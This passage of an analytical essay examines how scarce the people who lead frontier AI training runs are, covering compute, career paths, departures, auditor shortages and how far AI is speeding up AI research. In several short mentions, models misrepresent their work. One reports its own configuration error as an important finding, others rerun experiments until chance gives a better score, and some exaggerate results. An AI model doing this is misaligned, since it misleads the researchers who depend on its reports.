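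About 9.5 million H100 equivalents were therefore outside the five labs. In principle, they could supply 14 more labs of xAI's size, or 950 projects with 10,000 chips each, the scale that Chinese recruiters now look for in a candidate's experience. Far fewer such projects exist. The owners use their chips to serve customers, recommend videos, generate images and do scientific work. A company that can download a good open-weight model has little reason to spend heavily on pretraining a slightly worse one. Organisations willing to commit that many chips to one training effort are scarce.

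Compute may soon become more concentrated. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20 percent of the world's AI compute. If they quadruple their compute every year while the world's triples, a 20 percent share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80 percent in five. Epoch offers this only as an illustration, and chip production might not keep up. But if it happened, researchers would have fewer employers where they could lead one of the largest training runs.

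### How much of the shortage of experience comes from compute

Proven leads are probably scarce mostly because few organisations devote enough compute to frontier training. The number of lead posts limits the number of proven leads, and each post exists only because an organisation paid for a large run. At organisations that did pay, such as DeepSeek, people without frontier experience learned the work. A shortage of able people also explains little of Zhipu's lag.

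Meta is the main reason for doubt. Its earlier team had access to many thousands of chips and had led several large runs, so it had the experience that a count of proven leads measures. It still produced Llama 4, and Meta then hired people from its rivals instead of giving the same team more chips. That may have been an expensive mistake, since nobody knows what the old team could have done with Prometheus. But the case suggests that leading large runs doesn't by itself make someone good at it, and that the ability to get the most out of a given amount of compute is rarer than experience using it.

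Compute therefore explains the shortage of people who can bring a lab within a year of the frontier much better than it explains the shortage of people who can put a lab in the lead. The only evidence on the second group comes from a handful of companies where staff, chips and management all changed at once.

If substitution is as hard as the interviews suggest, researchers and owners of compute also depend on each other. A lab with a million chips loses a lot when its best leads leave, but those leads can do the same work at only about five other places.

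## Estimate how fast the supply can grow

A forecast of the number of run leads depends on how long people take to learn the job and how many lead positions open each year. It also has to account for AI systems, which already do part of the work and may reduce the need for more researchers.

### From student to run lead

The table breaks the route into steps. The times are rough estimates from individual careers, because no systematic data seem to exist.

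| Step | Compute needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Learn mathematics, programming and machine learning | Almost none | 3 to 9 years at university |
| Train small models from start to finish | One chip to a few hundred | A few months to a year |
| Do useful work on one part of a frontier model | The lab's own chips and software | A few months |
| Lead one part, such as the data or a stage of RL training | Thousands of chips | One or two large runs |
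| Share the lead of a whole effort | Tens of thousands of chips | One or two more large runs |

A student can learn to train small models almost anywhere, as Pan's group at Berkeley showed when it spent about $30 on its small reasoning model. They learn everything after that inside organisations that train large models.

Newcomers seem to become useful quickly. Half of Anthropic's researchers had been there for less than ten months in August 2026, and the company could hardly have kept improving its models if recruits needed years to become useful. Becoming a lead takes longer, because people can take part only in the training runs their employer starts. If a lab starts a large run every six to 12 months and a recruit needs two to four of them, becoming a lead takes one to four years.

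Some well-known careers fit that range. Alec Radford joined OpenAI in 2016 and led the work on its first GPT model, released in June 2018. Yao Shunyu finished his doctorate at Princeton in 2024, spent about a year at OpenAI and was leading Tencent's work on large models by the end of 2025. ByteDance's Wu Yonghui took far longer, but for most of that time nobody was training models of this kind. He joined Google in 2008, worked on search for years and later had a senior role in developing Gemini, released in December 2023.

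These examples probably make the job look quicker to learn than it is, because all three men succeeded. Radford's run needed only eight chips for a month, so he could make many more attempts than anyone can at today's scale. Yao's title doesn't show that he had led a frontier-scale run before Tencent hired him.

### Interns in China and the United States

Chinese companies seem to let people start earlier. One student intern told 36Kr, in the article that 华尔街见闻 carried, that his manager had promised him 3 million yuan a year after graduation. The company evidently treats the internship as the start of the job. Zhipu goes further by linking work at the company to university study. Its chief scientist, Tang Jie, supervises students at Tsinghua University, and many students join Zhipu hoping he will supervise their master's degree or doctorate.

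The best evidence that interns do real research comes from DeepSeek. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the group-comparison method that DeepSeek later used to train R1. Its first three authors, Zhihong Shao, Peiyi Wang and Qihao Zhu, did the work as interns. Eleven months later, all three were among R1's 18 core contributors.

Most interns probably don't get such a chance. 36Kr compares the work companies want from many young recruits to peeling onions and garlic in a restaurant kitchen. High pay shows that employers value interns, but it doesn't show that interns get to work on a main training run.

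American labs are more open to interns than their reputation suggests. Google has long taken student researchers. One of its interns, Aidan Gomez, was still an undergraduate when he co-wrote the 2017 paper on the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. OpenAI has run a six-month residency for people from other fields. But labs have become much more secretive since 2017, and a student who wants to publish and will soon return to a university could reveal a lab's training methods. No American or Chinese lab seems to publish how many interns work on its main models, so the size of the difference between the two countries is unknown.

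An intern who sees two large training runs before graduating might be ready to lead a year or two sooner than someone who joins a lab after a doctorate. That gives Chinese labs more candidates for the same number of lead posts.

Guohao Li, who founded the AI-agent start-up Eigent AI, claimed in July 2026 that China's talent pool is 100 times larger than America's. No available count comes close to that.

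| Measure | China | United States | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of NeurIPS authors working in the country, 2025 | 41% | 34% | 1.2 |
| Share of NeurIPS authors with a first degree from the country, 2025 | 57% | 13% | 4.4 |
| Science and engineering doctorates a year, as CSET projected for 2025 | 77,000 | 40,000 | 1.9 |
| Run leads (a recruiter's figure for China, a rough estimate for American labs) | 200 | 100 | 2 |

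If the two countries' combined share of NeurIPS authors stayed the same, America's share would have to be below 1 percent for the claim to hold. The claim would be more plausible if it referred only to students who work on large models before they graduate. If American labs gave 20 students a year that chance, China would need only 2,000 a year to reach a ratio of 100. But that ratio would reflect how few places American labs offer, not how many talented people either country has.

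### Fewer beginners and fewer professors

SignalFire found that 12 of the largest American technology companies hired about 65 percent fewer new graduates than in 2019, and young start-ups about 76 percent fewer. AI now does much of the routine coding that graduates used to do in their first 12 to 18 months while they learned from colleagues. Graduates of the best computer science courses are now twice as likely to found a company as 2022 graduates were. They learn a lot from founding a company, but they rarely learn how to run ten thousand chips.

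SignalFire warns that the industry could run short of leaders in five to ten years. A shortage in frontier research would probably come later, if at all, because SignalFire's data cover technology companies in general, while frontier labs have been hiring very quickly. Most people who could lead a run by 2031 are already working or studying, and the 20,900 research staff Zeki tracks are plenty to fill a few dozen posts a year.

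Losing teachers could do more lasting damage. *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (Frazier and Chandar, 2026) describes friends and colleagues leaving Stanford and the University of Texas for AI companies. If 100 professors left, and each would have trained one new PhD graduate a year, universities would produce up to 100 fewer graduates a year. The loss of trained researchers would be smaller if other professors took over the students, or if the students followed their professors to companies and learned there.

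Earlier departures seem to have harmed students. Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin, in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (2024), found that when AI professors left for industry, fewer students from their universities founded AI start-ups. The study measured start-ups rather than research careers, but both depend on what students learn from professors.

Students may also decide that a doctorate takes too long. In *When We Did Research By Hand*, Liu (2026) looks back on a doctorate begun at Carnegie Mellon University in 2021, and doesn't know what to tell younger students who ask whether five years or more still makes sense. If many students share this doubt, fewer will finish doctorates around 2031, though some will go straight to a lab and could learn the work sooner.

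### A projection of run leads

The number of proven leads next year is the number who stay in the field plus the number of people who lead for the first time:

*L*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − *x*)*L*ₜ + *f*(*c* + *g*)*P*ₜ

Here *L* is the number of proven leads and *P* is the number of lead posts. Each year, a share *x* of proven leads leave the field, a share *c* of posts change hands, and the number of posts grows by *g*. Newcomers fill a share *f* of the openings.

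The table is an illustration, not a forecast, and all its rates are guesses. It starts from about 100 proven leads at American labs and 54 lead posts, the middle of the earlier estimate. It assumes that each year 5 percent of leads leave the field and 30 percent of posts change hands.

| Scenario | Yearly growth in lead posts | Openings that newcomers fill | New leads in the first year | Proven leads after five years |
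|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed circle | None | One third | 5 | 102 |
| Steady growth | 20% | Half | 14 | 170 |
| Rapid growth | 50% | Three quarters | 32 | 480 |

In the closed circle, the number of leads barely changes, however many talented graduates apply. Steady growth adds 70 leads in five years, but this result is fairly sensitive to the guesses. There would be about 216 leads if newcomers filled three quarters of the openings instead of half, and about 144 if 10 percent left the field each year.

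Rapid growth would require 410 lead posts after five years, nearly eight times as many as now. This is hard to imagine unless many more organisations commit compute to frontier training. If compute instead concentrates in two or three labs, an outcome closer to the first row is more likely.

Tracking the share *f* also helps test whether ability is rare. If labs keep hiring proven leads from one another when thousands of experienced research staff are available, they presumably doubt that many of those staff could do the job.

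### How much research work AI already does

AI can add research labour much faster than universities or labs can train people. The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 percent, to help from AI, and was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change.

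The estimate is very uncertain. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the figure falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other labs' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the 80 percent figure.

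If progress has doubled, AI must have multiplied researchers' work by much more than two, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

If the pace of overall progress doubles while compute grows at its old rate, training methods have to improve two to three times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally for improving them, and the number of experiments stays the same, research labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or about four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings Cotra's estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally put their own gain at about 12 times.

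The squaring in this calculation assumes that the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 1. Suppose the inputs in the earlier formula for separating talent from compute have equal weight, compute is fixed, and methods have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Labour must rise about sixfold if σ is 1 and about 14-fold if σ is two thirds. If σ is 0.5, no amount of labour is enough. So if METR is right, either labour can replace experiments more easily than the most cautious lab researchers expected in 2024, or AI is also helping Anthropic get more out of each experiment.

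Cotra compares a tenfold increase in labour to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside, and thinks Anthropic probably couldn't have matched it by hiring any number of people. A larger team has to coordinate and often duplicates work, problems that one person working ten times as fast doesn't have.

More direct measurements show smaller gains. In a note for METR, Kwa (2026) used Anthropic's report that its contributors were adding eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Coding is only part of research, but all his models implied that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's output. He assumed that the new code was as good as the old and no longer than necessary, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusions.

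METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small experiment in which people had eight hours to make a training script run faster. METR randomly assigned them Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group matched the other group's eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The gain over working without any AI is presumably larger, but the task had an obvious measure of success.

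JS Denain of Epoch AI said in *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain* (Lambert, 2026) that the labs' published figures weren't very strong evidence that AI would soon do the whole job of a researcher. He said this in September, before METR's report, which makes a large speed-up more likely. But a researcher can work much faster with AI and still be necessary.

### Which skills lose value first

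Skills lose scarcity value first where a computer can easily check the result, as with writing code or making a program run faster. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on the regular work of Epoch's staff. They dropped a simple chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

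Models were worse at judging results. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment for Epoch, it set the answer length limit so low that 22 percent of runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found in November that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. But the best model, Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 82 percent of the marks, compared with 65 percent for the leaders in October. If the two rounds are comparable, the remaining gap could close soon.

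*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a harder test, in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of chip time to find a new training technique. Owen and Bye compared the results with those of a technique from a recent human-written paper that neither model had seen. Sol's technique achieved at most 15 percent of the human technique's gain, after adjusting for its slower training, and Sol seems to have produced it by copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real gain. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score.

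Getting a known idea to work is still a scarce skill in at least some cases, so coming up with ideas may not be the only research skill that stays valuable. Newer models that had probably memorised the paper didn't match its result, and one gave up on the technique after several failed experiments. Owen and Bye tested only one technique, so the 15 percent is a poor guide to AI research in general.

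Judgement about what to try should become more valuable for a while, because AI can suggest and code experiments much faster than labs can add chips to run them. Suppose a lab can run ten experiments, and the value of possible experiments is spread evenly between 0 and 1. If its staff propose 20, choosing ten at random gives an average value of 0.5, and perfect judgement gives 0.74. If AI increases the number of proposals to 200, random choice still gives 0.5 but perfect judgement gives 0.97, so the benefit of perfect judgement roughly doubles, from 0.24 to 0.47.

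The benefit would be smaller if the 200 proposals were much alike, and AI systems tend to get stuck on similar ideas. *Fork-and-Flush* (Papailiopoulos, 2026) found that separate runs of the same research agent often levelled off at very different scores, and that a lot of extra compute didn't close the gap. A person with good research taste could tell the agent to try something else.

A simple automatic rule also helped. It periodically split the agent into several copies, each with the files so far but a fresh conversation, and continued from whichever copy did best. Across 13 tasks, this raised the average score by 66 percent over a single run with the same compute. So software can already replace some of what looks like judgement.

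The premium for judgement will last only until models acquire it. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027. Such extrapolations can easily be wrong, but even if this happened several years later, it would matter to someone starting a doctorate now, who would finish around 2031.

### Evaluators and auditors

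Models that exaggerate their results create more work for people who can check them, including outside the labs. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026) summarizes, in Chinese, an August Business Insider report on METR's difficulty in hiring. METR had 35 staff and offered up to $503,000 a year. Its founder, Beth Barnes, said it could raise the money to grow many times larger but couldn't find the people.

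This shortage is partly due to what METR can pay. Its president, Chris Painter, says its pay is similar to the labs' but doesn't include shares. Even METR's top offer is less than half the average cost of an Anthropic employee. To protect its independence, METR also accepts no money from frontier labs or their staff. For the same reason, an auditor may have to turn away former lab employees who still hold very valuable shares in their old employer.

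Demand for auditors is rising quickly. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) reported in November that too few people had the skills to staff a strong system like the one proposed in Massachusetts, which would let auditors see models before release and question companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reported in December that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month.

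The labs are also turning to the same few organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on November 16. One was METR, which had finished its work at Anthropic less than three weeks earlier.

The number of people needed is small by the labs' standards. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the Anthropic assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for 11 weeks. Permanent teams of that size at all six companies would need 15 people, equal to more than 40 percent of METR's staff. They would cover only one question, how much AI speeds up research. If a full audit needed four such teams at each company, the total would be 60 people.

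Painter thinks the field could grow very quickly once the industry or the government sets clear rules, because more lab employees would then be willing to join. Irwin's report warns that training people may take longer than many realise. Both could be right, since hiring experienced lab staff is much faster than training newcomers. But hiring lab staff takes them away from the labs' own research and safety teams. Newcomers need access to frontier models to learn the work, and the companies they would audit control that access.

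## Check the estimate against departures and threats to leave

If a lab can't do without certain researchers, it should fall behind after they leave. Many famous researchers have left leading labs since 2024, so there are plenty of cases to check. Threats to leave are also evidence, because an employer that gives in to one presumably thinks it has a lot to lose.

### How to test a departure

An analysis of a departure starts with when the people left and what they did at the lab. It then compares the lab's models with its rivals' before and after the loss. The later comparison has to wait because researchers settle most of a model's design before the training run, which takes about three months. The first model made entirely without the people who left probably appears six to 12 months after their departure.

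A small calculation shows how large a loss must be before outsiders could notice it. Suppose a departure cuts the lab's rate of progress by a fraction *d*, and the lab recovers steadily over *T* months. The ground it loses, in months, is

*G* = ½*dT*

If a star accounts for 2 percent of a lab's progress and a successor needs six months to get up to speed, the lab loses 0.06 months of progress, or about two days. If a team of 20 accounts for 30 percent and takes a year to replace, the lab loses 1.8 months. The gaps between leading labs change by weeks with each release, so benchmark scores might show the loss of the team but not of the star.

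Departures can also look more harmful than they are. People who leave often join a rival and speed it up, so the gap between the two labs widens even if the old lab carries on as before. People also leave labs that are already struggling. Five current and former Google DeepMind employees gave Nolan various reasons for departures there, including frustration over Google's position in the AI race.

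### OpenAI since 2024

OpenAI lost much of its research leadership in 2024. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, left in May, and John Schulman, a co-founder, went to Anthropic in August. Mira Murati, the technology chief, Bob McGrew, the research chief, and Barret Zoph, a research vice-president, announced their departures on the same day in September. Alec Radford, who had led the first GPT model, left in December. *OpenAI 2024-2025* (2026), a blogger's history, also lists the departures of the heads of three teams that worked on safety or on preparing for advanced AI. Those three departures are poor evidence about OpenAI's ability to train models, though they may matter a great deal in other ways.

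OpenAI kept producing leading models after the September departures. About 19 months later, in spring 2026, its GPT-5.5 was the strongest model in the US government's comparison with DeepSeek V4 Pro. But its lead shrank. Rivals needed two to six months to match o1 in 2024, and by autumn 2026 Anthropic and Google were level or ahead. If OpenAI lost six months of lead in two years, its rivals made 30 months of progress in 24, so OpenAI moved at 80 percent of their speed.

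Departures can explain only part of that, because OpenAI's lead was already small before most of these people left. In spring 2024, SemiAnalysis' *OpenAI Is Doomed* described many companies as close to GPT-4 and argued that the largest could match it with enough compute.

Trouble with pretraining would be a more specific sign of damage. GPT-5, released in August 2025, used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February, possibly because OpenAI could no longer manage very large runs without people like Radford. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* attributes the change to better returns from later training stages, on which developers had until recently spent about a hundredth as much compute as on pretraining. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points to a shortage of chips. It cites an estimate that OpenAI had around 500,000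 GPUs, at least 200,000 of which would have been needed for one run of 10²⁷ operations. Both explanations could hold without a loss of talent, but they don't rule one out, since a lab short of pretraining leads would also find the later stages more attractive.

The later losses were small compared with the size of the lab. At least seven researchers went to Meta in the summer of 2025. Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025) describes a research lab of 500 people, so seven would be 1.4 percent of them. Jerry Tworek, who had worked on OpenAI's reasoning models from their earliest stage, announced his departure on January 5, 2026, according to Core Memory's *He Left OpenAI To Think Bigger* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) reports that OpenAI cancelled a model called Astra 6.1 that September because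 it was unreliable and often ignored instructions. Nothing public connects the failure with Tworek's exit. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by November, so fixing the problem seems to have taken about two months.

Losing people who find new ideas could take much longer to hurt a lab, because it can use their old ideas for years before it needs new ones. McGrew argues in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* that the main ingredients of human-level AI (transformers, large-scale pretraining and reasoning) already exist, which would make such losses less worrying. If he is wrong, two years is too short a time to judge the effect of losing these people.

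### Google DeepMind in 2026

DeepMind's losses are more recent. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, went to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, went to Anthropic. Two of Jumper's AlphaFold colleagues soon followed him. In August Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le left to found Discovery Loop. The same afternoon, Demis Hassabis said he would hand daily control of DeepMind to its technology chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu.

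Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied for the lead on Epoch AI's general index in October, four months after Shazeer left and two months after Dean did. That is weak evidence that Google can manage without them, because they could have shaped much of the model before leaving. A fair test requires models that Google designs after August, most of which should appear in 2027. Even then, a poor result could be due to the change of management.

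Argon came out about six weeks after the model it tied with. If DeepMind's next generation comes out six months behind its rivals, a chip shortage is unlikely to be the reason, because DeepMind still has Google's compute. If the lag stays under two or three months, these departures probably did Google little harm.

### Companies that lost their core teams

Small companies are more exposed to departures than large ones. In July 2026, Lilian Weng became the fourth co-founder to leave Thinking Machines Lab within a year, according to Axios. She said the role was harming her health, and within days The Information reported that she was rejoining OpenAI. Invezz's *Inside the great AI talent war draining startups, powering Big Tech's ambitions* counts five founding members who went to Meta and names four employees who went to OpenAI. With Weng, that makes ten people, about a sixth of the company's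 first 60 or so staff. One of the ten, Joshua Gross, had built its main product, Tinker.

Thinking Machines never had a leading model, so we can't judge the effect of the departures by whether it lost a lead. Investors apparently didn't consider the early departures fatal. The company had raised money at a valuation of about $12 billion, and Invezz reports that it was discussing a new round at up to $50 billion after many of these people had left, though those talks may not lead to a deal.

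A larger rival hiring away a company's core team seems to be the clearest test, because the loss is large and sudden, but a lack of compute can have the same effect. Character.AI largely stopped building its own frontier models after Google took its two founders in August 2024. Its interim chief executive, Dom Perella, told the Financial Times that such models had become too expensive for a start-up to train, so a lack of compute would probably have stopped the company anyway.

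Character.AI declared bankruptcy in October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. By then it had faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users. The lawsuits would have damaged the company even if both founders had stayed, so its bankruptcy is weak evidence of how replaceable they were.

Windsurf did better. After Google hired its chief executive, Varun Mohan, and other key staff in July 2025, another start-up, Cognition, bought the rest of the company within days and kept its coding product going. Windsurf mostly adapted and packaged models, which may be easier to hand over than a frontier training run. Founders also tend to accept these deals when they expect to lose to competitors, so the failures that follow exaggerate the effect of losing the team.

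### ByteDance's second teams

ByteDance prepares for departures by keeping two similar teams in each core research area, according to an employee quoted in the 36Kr article carried by 华尔街见闻. The employee added that even someone leaving a central post would have little effect. A headhunter said that ByteDance recruits steadily whether or not it is short of people.

A second team is a form of insurance. Let *c* be its yearly cost, *q* the chance of losing the first team in a given year, *m* the months of delay it would save, and *D* the cost of each month's delay. The insurance pays for itself if

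*qmD* > *c*

A second team of twenty researchers at 3 million yuan each costs 60 million yuan a year, or about $8 million. If there is a 10 percent chance of losing the first team, and the second would then save six months, the second team is worth having when a month's delay costs more than 100 million yuan (about $14 million). One full experiment on a large model can cost that much, so the price looks reasonable for ByteDance. Both teams also do useful research in normal years. But the second team needs chips as well as salaries, so only a company with plenty of compute can protect itself this way.

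The insurance seems to have worked at least partly. ByteDance's model team lost nearly 70 key technical staff in 2025, yet its video model Seedance became a great success in 2026. There are no public figures on how many of the 70 worked on video. ByteDance also tried to keep its remaining AI employees by giving them special shares with a fixed price and a chance to sell them back. 36Kr suspects that the departures prompted this. ByteDance would have had less reason to pay for these shares if it could lose anyone without harm.

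### The letter of November 2023

The most successful threat to leave came after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on November 17, 2023. Three days later, 747 of its 770 employees (97 percent) had signed a letter threatening to quit and join Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned and reversed the decision, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The signatories included Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman. The board refused at first, but within five days of the dismissal it agreed to Altman's return, and most of the directors who had removed him gave up their seats.

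The letter is poor evidence that OpenAI's researchers were individually irreplaceable. Many of the 747 signatories weren't researchers. The threat worked because nearly everyone made it together and had somewhere else to work. SBS's *OpenAI is in crisis* quotes the letter's claim that Microsoft had promised jobs to all OpenAI employees. City AM's *OpenAI employees threaten mass exodus unless board resigns* adds that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, would lead the new research unit at Microsoft.

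OpenAI's investors were also trying to bring Altman back, and Microsoft had signalled that it wouldn't object, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. So the board might have given way to a smaller revolt, or to investors alone. The letter made it very hard to hold out, because the board would have been left governing a company with 23 employees if everyone who signed had quit.

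### Researchers and company policy in 2026

Researchers had more political influence in 2026, but that influence is much harder to trace to scarcity. Brockman and his wife had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections). At a tense meeting in May, employees pressed OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, about the company's links to the group, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. On June 1 OpenAI published *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), which said that the company didn't direct the group and had given no money to any super PAC.

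Stan (2026) reported in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* that Brockman later told staff he had no plans to give a second $25 million and called the matter "so much of a distraction". Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, credits the employees. That is plausible, but the concession was small. The money equals about half a year's pay for one star researcher at Meta's 2025 rates, so dropping the donation made sense if it kept even one such person from leaving.

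OpenAI's change of mind on regulation has several possible causes. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, very late, a California bill on independent audits. Researchers told Curi they had helped cause this change, and an OpenAI investor said AI chief executives must embrace regulation to keep top researchers. OpenAI's spokesperson said its positions depend on what it sees in its own technology and how quickly capabilities advance. Other people close to the companies said executives were responding to public hostility and wanted to shape the regulation they now expected.

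All of these explanations could be true at once, and OpenAI's agents had also caused several security incidents that year. It would help to know whether employees who threatened to resign got more than those who only complained, but nobody seems to have published that.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a petition signed by 1,171 people who work at several frontier companies, contains no threat to resign. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. The number of signatories equals less than 6 percent of the 20,900 research staff whom Zeki tracks. They include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Both companies publicly supported the petition, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), so signing it was not much of a revolt against either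 employer. Meta is the exception, because its AI chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed and Mark Zuckerberg spoke out against the idea the same day.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that this influence can count for little outside the companies. Researchers could slow Anthropic's next model, but that didn't give them similar leverage with a customer willing to do without it. Curi reports that researchers complicated Anthropic's attempts to reach a deal. But *Anthropic – Pentagon emails reveal the real fight* (Constantin, 2026) describes emails in which Amodei himself argued for limits on the use of the company's models, so Anthropic might have taken the same position without pressure from staff. The Pentagon didn't give way and blacklisted Anthropic from military contracts. An appeals court upheld that decision in September, according to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting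 of Anthropic* (Federal Times, 2026). *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the vote was 2 to 1 and that Anthropic asked for the rehearing in October.

OpenAI also showed that it would let some critics go. On October 1 it announced that it had dismissed three researchers, who had all regularly posted about AI safety, according to The Straits Times. The company told CBS News (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026) that they had mishandled sensitive information and broken its trust. Outsiders can't tell whether their criticism contributed to the decision. At least two of them worked on safety and alignment, so their dismissal doesn't show whether OpenAI would treat the leader of its next pretraining run the same way.

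### One star, a team and a whole staff

The formula for lost ground also gives a rough measure of bargaining power. If a year of normal progress is worth *V* to the lab, and *T* is in years, a departure costs the lab ½*dTV*. The table uses invented values for *d* and *T* and sets *V* at $10 billion.

| Who leaves | First cut in progress | Time to recover | Cost to the lab | Cost per leaver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
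| One ordinary researcher | 0.05% | 2 months | $0.4 million | $0.4 million |
| One star | 2% | 6 months | $50 million | $50 million |
| A team of 20 | 30% | 1 year | $1.5 billion | $75 million |
| A research staff of 1,000 | 100% | 2 years | $10 billion | $10 million |

A star's bargaining power depends on real scarcity. If a deputy can take over at once, *T* is close to zero and so is the cost. Some employers already refuse to bargain at this level. *Anthropic CEO急了* (凤凰网, 2026) reports Amodei as saying that Anthropic won't raise pay to stop rivals from hiring its people and will let them go if OpenAI or DeepMind offers more. He worries that such raises would be unfair to other staff and damage the company's culture. This policy is easier for Anthropic than for most employers, since many of its employees own valuable shares.

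A team's bargaining power depends on some scarcity, but mainly of knowledge that its members share. Each member of a team of 20 may be replaceable while the other 19 are there to teach a successor. If all 20 leave together, the recipe and the memory of failed experiments may go with them. Good records or a second team can therefore greatly reduce the team's bargaining power, even if its members are brilliant.

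Employees who leave together can have great power even if none of them has a rare skill. In the example, an ordinary researcher's share of the damage rises from $0.4 million to $10 million because everyone else leaves too. No lab could hire and train 1,000 people at once, however many qualified candidates there were. The staff need only agree and have an employer ready to take them. OpenAI's employees had both in 2023, along with a simple demand that almost all of them supported. This would be much harder for several thousand employees who disagree about regulation and would lose unvested shares by leaving.

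### Why the owner of the chips has the advantage

Researchers who leave a lab lose access to its chips. Their new employer has to find compute for them, and its existing staff already compete for what it has. At OpenAI, research chief Mark Chen helps rank about 300 projects and decide which ideas get compute, according to Core Memory. Researchers who join a rival would presumably have their projects ranked in a similar way.

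A lab's whole research staff is worth less to a rival than to the lab it leaves. A rival that doubles its research staff without adding chips makes much less than twice the progress, while the old lab would lose nearly all of its progress. Researchers who founded their own company would also be short of chips, because even the richest companies need time to build data centres.

In 2023 Microsoft was an unusually good destination because it supplied the chips that OpenAI used. A walkout would have left OpenAI with compute but nobody to run it, while Microsoft had both the chips and the staff. So when judging a threat to leave, it helps to check who owns the lab's data centres. DeepMind's researchers would lose access to Google's chips if they left. Anthropic's researchers might be in a better position, because Amazon supplies some of Anthropic's compute, trains its own models and could use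 more good researchers. Anthropic's contracts would presumably prevent them from using that compute for a while.

A lab can also keep selling its existing models after its researchers leave, so a walkout threatens the next model long before it threatens revenue. That gives managers time to negotiate, recruit or promote deputies. AI that does more of the research would give them more time by helping the remaining staff keep experiments going. Axios reports that some researchers already expect their bargaining power to shrink for this reason and want to use it while they can.
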